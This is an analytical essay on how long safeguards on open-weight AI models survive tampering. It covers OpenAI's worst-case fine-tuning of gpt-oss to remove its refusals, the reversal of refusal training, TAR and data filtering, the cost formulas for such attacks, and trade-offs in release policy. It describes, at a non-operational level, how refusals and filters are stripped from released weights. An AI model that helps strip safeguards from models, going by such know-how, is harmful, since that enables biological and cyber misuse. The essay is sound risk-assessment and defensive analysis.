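OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with technical skill, good training software, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Few of the people who remove refusals from released models have anything like these resources.

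The team trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. The team then trained one version in biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

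The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model's capability is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so a version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below it too.

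### What the tests found

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and below it on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. But on four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests.

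It matters which version of a model a developer tests. In one internal test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model did better than human experts.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. No version of gpt-oss outscored o3, and none of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

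A real attacker might do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data, better supporting software or further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the scores. An attacker in late 2026 also has better tools than OpenAI had in 2025. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

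### What one more release adds

Wallace and colleagues also considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. They compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one of the other models came close to the unaltered version. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open-weight models could do.

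OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. Its estimate of gpt-oss's marginal risk is therefore cautious, because equally thorough training might have closed some of the gap between those models and gpt-oss.

Marginal risk can mislead when many developers rely on it. Suppose each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the score has risen 20 points, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Zhang adds that people often struggle to agree on the baseline for such comparisons.

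OpenAI's approach allowed it to release gpt-oss because the altered model seemed weak enough. If that model had reached the "High" level, the test would have revealed the danger without reducing it, and OpenAI would have had to keep the weights private or accept the risk. A comparison with other models could support release only if equally dangerous weights were already public, and even then it would show only that releasing another set adds little risk.

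Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as TAR, and investment in society's own defences. Outside testers had already broken TAR.

### Larger models have more to hide

Worst-case testing becomes more important as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) present software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on the WMDP-Bio benchmark by the share of harmful requests it complies with.

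In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while those with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. At those rates, the score, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the original models would see low scores at every size and miss most of the difference between small and large models.

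Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. The measure is rough because it assumes a model answers harmful questions as accurately as the harmless ones in WMDP-Bio, itself a flawed test. Still, accuracy rose with size, and refusals hid the increase.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In general ability, the gap is now about three or four months. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

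The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure for GLM-5.3 that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and its gap grew by a day every day after that.

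AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. The ability may have existed for longer than the lag indicates, since companies can use a model privately before releasing it.

### Tests of later releases

Open-weight models have become much better at hacking since gpt-oss. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American governments' testing centres published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average,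 compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3, given initial access, could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would often be harder. Even so, the result shows how assessments of marginal and absolute risk can differ. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, so the risk it added might seem modest, but it could already do something that none of the models in OpenAI's 2025 tests managed on similar tasks.

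Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, the two centres did not report training Kimi K3 to be more dangerous, so its worst case may be worse than their results suggest. It is unclear whether Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Google published tests like OpenAI's for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 or Gemma 4. Anthropic tested a copy of GLM-5.3 without refusals, but this was after the release, too late to affect the decision to release it. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed.

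Developers have little commercial reason to run worst-case tests, which are expensive and may give a company reason not to release a model it has already paid to train. Casper and colleagues observe that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and perhaps little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Testing the model without its refusals would therefore have added little, though further training could still reveal additional abilities.

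### Arguments over withholding

The case for holding back a dangerous model is that a developer can release it later but can't take it back once it's released. Developers can also release a model in stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. A delay is most useful if defenders use the time, for example to fix software or install protections.

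Others propose releasing the weights and strengthening society's defences, since defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 attack because commercial models had refused to analyse the attacker's real commands. This is a good reason to give defenders a model they control, but a company could do that without publishing the weights. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. The US government announced a clearinghouse in July 2026 to share reports of flaws found with AI, but Commey reports no figures yet on how much harm it has prevented.

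A third view is that restrictions do not achieve their purpose. Gomes points out that customers can also fine-tune closed models, and argues that restrictions push users towards informal channels and foreign providers with less oversight. Restrictions would also make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have GPUs, so many organisations elsewhere can get a capable model of their own only by downloading one.

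The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about evasion. Gomes's evidence for evasion comes largely from violations of chip controls, including those by a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted GPUs. This evidence shows that determined buyers get around export rules, but not how many attackers would find an equally good model if one developer withheld its own.

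Other developers may well publish something similar within months, which limits what one company can achieve by waiting. Those months still have some value to defenders, and if every developer assumes that others will publish anyway, none will wait. Governments could coordinate a delay, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, reports that the US government "debated a ban and declined it".

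### Whom a delay affects

Commey's paper turns part of this dispute into a mathematical model. It considers sophisticated attackers, casual attackers and defenders. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes, for example by stealing weights or waiting for a foreign release. Each group finds one at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The ability that an immediate release adds for a group, measured t years later, is

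q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute.

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers find substitutes for the model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it helps defenders more. But casual attackers have few alternatives, so they gain nearly the full value of q. And if defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers do, the release helps those attackers more than it helps defenders.

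A developer could give selected defenders early access, but this gives them a head start only if they finish installing protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. At Commey's baseline rates, they have about a 70% chance of doing so with a year of early access, and about a 7% chance with eleven days, the time Z.ai's security partners had with GLM-5.3.

Commey then scores four policies by their overall effect on welfare, where higher is better, and repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

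| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best policy, main range of assumptions | Best policy, wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then release | −1.07 | 31% of combinations | 24% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges made controlled access the best policy almost as often as immediate release with safeguards. The results are more useful for identifying what a developer would need to measure, especially the harm from casual attackers. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when that harm was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest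 quarter.

Removable safeguards matter in this model because they discourage casual attackers, even though sophisticated ones remove them. The baseline assumes safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse. By Commey's formula, controlled access would be better than immediate release with safeguards if that figure fell below about 42% and nothing else changed. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it probably falls when anyone can download a copy with the refusals already removed.

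## Costs and survival times compared

The older contests and the open-weight cases differ in what the attacker holds and in what the defender can still do after release.

| Case | What the attacker holds | Private trials? | Can the defender update? | Does one break serve everyone? | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Puzzles, and sometimes the code that makes them | Partly | Yes | Until the design changes | From a week to about two years for Yahoo's designs |
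| Malware detectors | A copy of the product, though not the vendor's server | Yes | Yes | Until the next update | An unchanged detector missed about half of new malware over two years |
| Refusal training (GLM-5.3) | All the weights | Yes | No | Yes | Six days at most |
| RepNoise and TAR | All the weights | Yes | No | Yes | About four months for TAR's published claim |
| SpecDef | All the weights | Yes | No | Yes | None, since its own developers published the attack |
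| Filtering (Deep Ignorance) | All the weights, but not the missing text | Yes | No | Yes | Partly undone in its developers' tests; outside challenge after 14 months |
| gpt-oss | All the weights | Yes | No | Yes | None assumed, since OpenAI removed the refusals itself before release |

The survival times measure two different things. The longest-lasting deployed safeguard held for six days, on a model that people wanted to alter. TAR's published claim stood for four months, from the preprint in August 2024 to the re-evaluation that December. Very little of that time can have gone into the attack, which took about one GPU-hour per run. Most of it presumably went into choosing defences to test, designing the tests and writing up the results. A claim about a defence that few people use can stand for years because nobody has checked it. On a popular model, the same protection would probably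 have lasted days rather than four months.

### A cost that falls every year

With so few observed lifetimes, the alternative is to estimate them from costs. The 2026 post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* offers a simple way to do this. Suppose that defeating a safeguard costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is C / g^t, and it reaches an attacker's budget B when

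t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The post's higher value for g is 4.2. This is the product of two estimates, that better software cuts the computing needed for a given performance to about a third each year and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. At that rate, a safeguard that costs $700,000 to defeat today would hold against someone with $10,000 to spend for ln(70) / ln(4.2) years, or just under three. If only hardware improved, g would be 1.4, and a safeguard that costs about $27,000 to defeat today would also hold against that budget for three years.

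The attack on Deep Ignorance, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, costs roughly $200 by the post's estimate. An attacker with $10,000 could therefore afford it on the day of release, and the formula gives a negative lifetime. For the filter to last three years, the attack would have to cost about 140 times as much at the slower rate and 3,700 times as much at the faster one.

Even $200 may be too high. Four such attacks took 17 hours on two GPUs, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate from this that a single run takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs $50. Both prices exclude the cost of the training text, and neither is for a complete recovery of the knowledge.

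### How uncertain the rate is

Nobody knows g precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the factor by which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year, and they range from 1.1 to 300. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Researchers mostly infer these rates from a small number of released models, often guessing how much computing went into each.

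The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed and finds progress of only about 1.6 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing so far, so better data can count as progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running models, not training them, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

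The table shows the formula's results for four of these software rates, each multiplied by 1.4 for hardware, and for a case in which only hardware improves.

| Software progress per year | g | How long a $700,000 safeguard outlasts a $10,000 budget | Cost needed today to last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 12.6 years | $27,000 |
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 2.2 | 5.3 years | $110,000 |
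| 3 times (the post's figure) | 4.2 | 3.0 years | $740,000 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 14 | 1.6 years | $27 million |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 84 | 1.0 year | $5.9 billion |

The lifetimes vary by a factor of about 13, and the starting cost needed for a safeguard to last three years varies by a factor of more than 200,000. So the formula is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting when one will fail.

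Hardware prices don't fall every year, and a shortage makes attacks on released models more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices for the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, had risen 40% by spring 2026 because demand had exceeded supply.

A more basic problem with using 4.2 is that most of the software rates describe training a new model, whose developer can choose a better design and better data. An attacker working on a released model has to keep the old design, and each fine-tuning step will take about as many operations in 2030 as it does now. The attack gets cheaper when chip prices fall, better training text becomes available, or somebody finds a better method. Methods improve suddenly. TAR, for example, went from resisting some attacks to failing every time once Qi and colleagues changed the training schedule slightly. A more realistic curve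 for the cost of an attack might follow hardware prices for a while and then drop suddenly at a time the formula can't predict.

### The ceiling set by training from scratch

The full rate of software progress does apply to training a new model. Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that no change to a model's weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. Nobody would pay more than the price of training a new model to restore an ability to a released one, so that price is the upper limit on C.

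The 2026 post illustrates this with Evo 2, an open-weight biological model, and estimates that the model cost $10 million to train. If training costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, training an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years and less than $10,000 in just under five. With hardware progress alone, the cost would take almost 14 years to reach $100,000.

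For smaller models, the maximum survival time is already short. Training one of the Deep Ignorance models takes about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. At the efficiency and the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that costs about $75,000. Even a perfect safeguard on a model of that size would hold against someone with $10,000 for only about 1.4 years if training costs fall at the faster rate, or six years at the slower one.

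The most an attacker would have to spend to get around a safeguard is probably less than the cost of training the original model. They can train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the computing. The attacker may also need the new model to cover only one subject, while the original training covered thousands. If another developer has released a similar model without the safeguard, the attacker only has to pay to download it.

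Training a capable model from scratch, however, takes experienced people as well as computing, so an attacker with enough money might still lack the skill to do it.

### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Most of the costs so far come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, whereas the most capable open-weight models are far larger. The 2026 post found no published measurements of how tamper resistance grows with size, so it assumed a power law:

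C = C₀ × (N / N₀)^k

Here C₀ is the known cost at size N₀, and C is the cost at size N. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

Two studies published since then allow a rough estimate of k. Maiwald and colleagues report the computing needed to restore filtered protein models at several sizes. Glarou and Jaggi report how many tokens it takes to restore filtered language models, with and without active suppression during training. Multiplying their token counts by model size gives the approximate computing needed.

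| Safeguard | Increase in size | Increase in attack cost | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, protein models (Maiwald and colleagues) | 20 times, to 3 billion parameters | 32 to 83 times | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Filtering, language models (Glarou and Jaggi) | 9 times, to 1 billion | 7 times | 0.9 |
| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 9 times, to 1 billion | 49 times | 1.8 |

After filtering alone, the number of tokens Glarou and Jaggi needed stayed roughly flat, falling from 130,000 in the smallest model to 100,000 in the largest. The total computing needed for the attack rose only because each token takes more computing in a larger model. With suppression, the token count itself rose more than fivefold.

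Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens, since they usually learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind, and this outweighed the faster learning.

For a very large model, a small difference in k greatly changes the cost of an attack. Suppose the attack on Deep Ignorance costs $200 at 7 billion parameters. If k is 1, it would cost $20,000 at 700 billion parameters, and an attacker with $10,000 could afford it after about two years if costs fall at the slower rate, or six months at the faster one. If k is 1.8, it would cost about $800,000, and the same attacker would have to wait about three years even at the faster rate.

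This is the best quantitative case for optimism about weight-level safeguards, but it extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The largest language model in Glarou and Jaggi's study is 700 times smaller than the hypothetical one, and they used a gentler suppression setting for it than for the others. In the protein models the growth seems to slow down, with k between 1.5 and 1.9 from 150 million to 650 million parameters but between 0.7 and 1.2 from 650 million to 3 billion. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their own defence, and inventors' figures have tended to shrink when others repeat the work.

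### Data and skill

Attackers pay for more than computing. The main expense of overcoming filtering could be training text, for which O'Brien and colleagues allowed tens of thousands of dollars, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far the need for data would hold attackers back.

Data costs don't fit the formula well, because the price of a collection of documents stays high until somebody shares a good one and then drops to almost nothing, rather than falling by a steady percentage. If the text costs $30,000 and the computing $200, defeating the safeguard initially costs about three times a $10,000 budget, and by the formula the safeguard would last a little over three years at the slower rate.

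The need for skill can disappear just as abruptly. Zhang divides attackers' technical sophistication into five levels. Someone who can run a downloaded model on their own equipment is at the second level, and someone who can change its weights is at the fourth. Once a copy without the safeguard has been uploaded, people at the second level can use it without the skills of the fourth. AI agents may also reduce the skill people need to carry out the attack themselves, and according to the 2026 post, only the money will matter if the agents are good enough.

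An agent that already knew the procedure could also avoid most of the extra computing that Anthropic needed when it first removed GLM-5.3's refusals. It could save the labour too, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

The $10,000 budget in these examples is modest. It falls in Zhang's second-lowest financial tier, which covers attackers with $1,000 to $50,000. Attackers in that tier could pay for any of the published attacks on RepNoise, TAR or filtering if they had the data.

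### How long each kind of safeguard might last

The ranges below are judgments based on thin evidence. They are for a model that people want to alter, with time measured from when someone capable begins work.

| Safeguard | Plausible lifetime | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Minutes to about a week | GLM-5.3, and removals on a laptop |
| Hardened post-training (such as TAR) | Hours to about four months | Second-party tests of small models |
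| Filtering, if the attacker has the data | Hours to days | Computing time for the Deep Ignorance attacks |
| Filtering, if the attacker must find the data | Months to perhaps two years | Estimated data costs and untested scaling |

The range for refusal training is the most reliable because it includes a real release. AISI also says that anyone with the weights can often reverse such training easily. The week may be too short an estimate for very large models that few people can run.

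For hardened post-training, survival times range from the computing time to how long TAR's claim survived, and recent work gives little reason to extend that range. Proud and Fram, who work at the company Reflection, wanted a method that a developer could apply after finding a dangerous ability in a finished model, and that would withstand attacks and leave related skills intact. They tested existing methods on harmless stand-ins for such abilities in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and none met all of these requirements.

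In one experiment, researchers tried to remove a model's ability to write programs in Perl without harming its ability in Python and Bash. Narrow changes to a single layer did this in all five attempts, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability in each of the five models. Changes to many layers were hard to stop in time. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, and in others its Bash ability declined before its Perl ability was gone.

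In another experiment, two models trained to withhold geography facts refused all 159 test questions. Without tampering with the models, Proud and Fram had a weaker model suggest answers and asked the defended models to judge each one. When the suggestions included the right answer, the defended models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for an unmodified model. The result is less striking across the full set of questions, where choosing the weaker model's most common suggestion worked about as well. It still suggests that the defended models retained much of the knowledge.

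Proud and Fram also strengthened refusals against one known way of removing them. The models then kept between 89% and nearly 100% of their refusals under that attack, but fine-tuning had defeated all of them by the first measurement, after eight steps. Preparing for one attack may therefore give a developer very little protection against a different one.

Filtering has the widest range, and a challenge published in October 2026 makes its upper end more doubtful. Without extra data or training, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of a filtered Deep Ignorance model in an equivalent form, so that it gave the same answers but learned differently. After the same short attack on WMDP-Bio, the rewritten model answered 69% of its training questions correctly, the same as the unfiltered model. The filtered model in its original form reached 59%. They could also slow the unfiltered model's learning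 until it looked more resistant than the filtered one. They conclude that the measured resistance came from the form the weights happened to be in, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

That conclusion goes further than the results. On questions the models had not trained on, the filtered model scored 45% in its original form and 54% after rewriting, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, so rewriting closed a little over half of the gap. The attack was short, with three runs of each version, and it used questions in the test's own format, which tends to exaggerate how quickly knowledge returns. The longer attack by O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers, and nobody has reported repeating it on a rewritten model. Until somebody does, two years should count as an optimistic upper limit.

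### Where the older contests mislead

The record of CAPTCHAs and malware detectors may make released weights look safer than they are, because defenders could update those systems but cannot update weights that other people already have. The two years that Yahoo's first CAPTCHA lasted are therefore a poor forecast of how long a safeguard in released weights will last.

Updating kept the service going, but it did little to make any single version last longer. Researchers found critical flaws in Yahoo's 2008 design within a week, about as long as GLM-5.3 kept its refusals. The rapid failure of each version must have had other causes, such as attempts that took little effort and the need to keep puzzles easy for people.

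In other respects, the older contests were harder for the defender. A spammer can use a program that fails most CAPTCHAs, but a model that refuses most requests is useless for a long task. Attackers could also hire people cheaply to solve CAPTCHAs, and malware detectors had to handle constant changes in ordinary software.

Filtering, which leaves knowledge out of a model, has no real counterpart in either contest. Every CAPTCHA required a skill that nearly all people have, and a detector that runs on a customer's machine has to contain whatever it uses to recognise malware, so neither defender could benefit from leaving information out. The closest parallel is the part of an antivirus product that stays on the vendor's server, but the vendor controls that server, whereas most of what a filter removes is still available in published papers. The older contests are therefore reasonable evidence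 about refusal training and methods like TAR, but almost none about filtering.

### Stopping casual misuse

A safeguard with such a short lifetime can still be worth something, because it doesn't have to stop everyone. Many people who might ask a model for something harmful won't spend $200 or a weekend to get an answer, so the safeguard turns them away.

This is right as long as casual users have to remove the safeguard themselves. Once altered copies are online, what matters is the budget of the best-funded person willing to share one. If the cost of defeating a safeguard falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, one that costs $700,000 to defeat today will hold against a lone attacker with $10,000 for three years. But if someone with $100,000 is willing to upload an altered copy, it will hold against casual users for only about 16 months.

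The benefit is therefore greatest for models that few people want to alter, and in places where altered copies are hard to find. For a model as popular as GLM-5.3, the benefit lasted days.

### Outlasting scarcity

A stronger objection is that three years is the wrong target. A safeguard only has to last until the ability it guards is easy to get elsewhere, because removing the safeguard after that adds little. That may not take long, since AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best available performance within a year.

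A target of several months is much easier to meet. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, a safeguard that costs about $23,000 to defeat today would stay above a $10,000 budget for seven months. At a factor of 14 a year, it would need to cost about $47,000 today. If the cost of attacking a filtered model does grow in proportion to the model's size, attacking a very large one would cost close to $23,000, not counting the cost of data.

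However, the lags measure how soon an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. The objection depends on how soon after a developer releases the most capable open-weight model another developer will release an equally capable one without safeguards. That could be weeks or a year, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. The objection also depends on other developers being careless. If all of them protected their models, the ability would stay scarce for longer, and each safeguard would have to hold for longer too.

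Price also affects how scarce an ability is. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. An ability that is available but expensive may become common only when a cheap model has it.

How much a few months' delay helps defenders depends on how they use it. *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A safeguard that holds for another half year would help here only if software makers used the time to get fixes to users faster.

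### Giving up full release

Developers can also withhold something needed to run the model. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to do this besides encryption. In split deployment, the user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. Hardware locking ties a model to specific secure chips, so a copy won't run on any others.

Split deployment restores much of the control that a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer can watch requests, close accounts and update the part on the server, and an attacker can't test a complete model in private. But the attacker can try to reconstruct the hidden part, or train a substitute for it on the server's responses. Casper and colleagues say this is easy if the hidden part is small. Nobody has established how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the share of it that is hidden. Hiding more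 would presumably help, but a model that runs mostly on the developer's server is close to an ordinary closed one. Split models are also slow, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token the model writes.

Hardware locking gives the user the whole model but lets it run only as the chip allows. As with pay-TV cards, the danger is that customers own the hardware and can work on it unsupervised, and one person who extracts the weights can publish them. Locking requires specialised chips, which smaller developers may be unable to afford. Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful in niche applications at best.

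They don't count either arrangement as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. People who choose open-weight models to avoid depending on a supplier would lose much of that independence. Casper and colleagues suggest using such arrangements for a trial period, so the developer can watch how people use a model, and still change its safeguards, before deciding whether to publish the weights.
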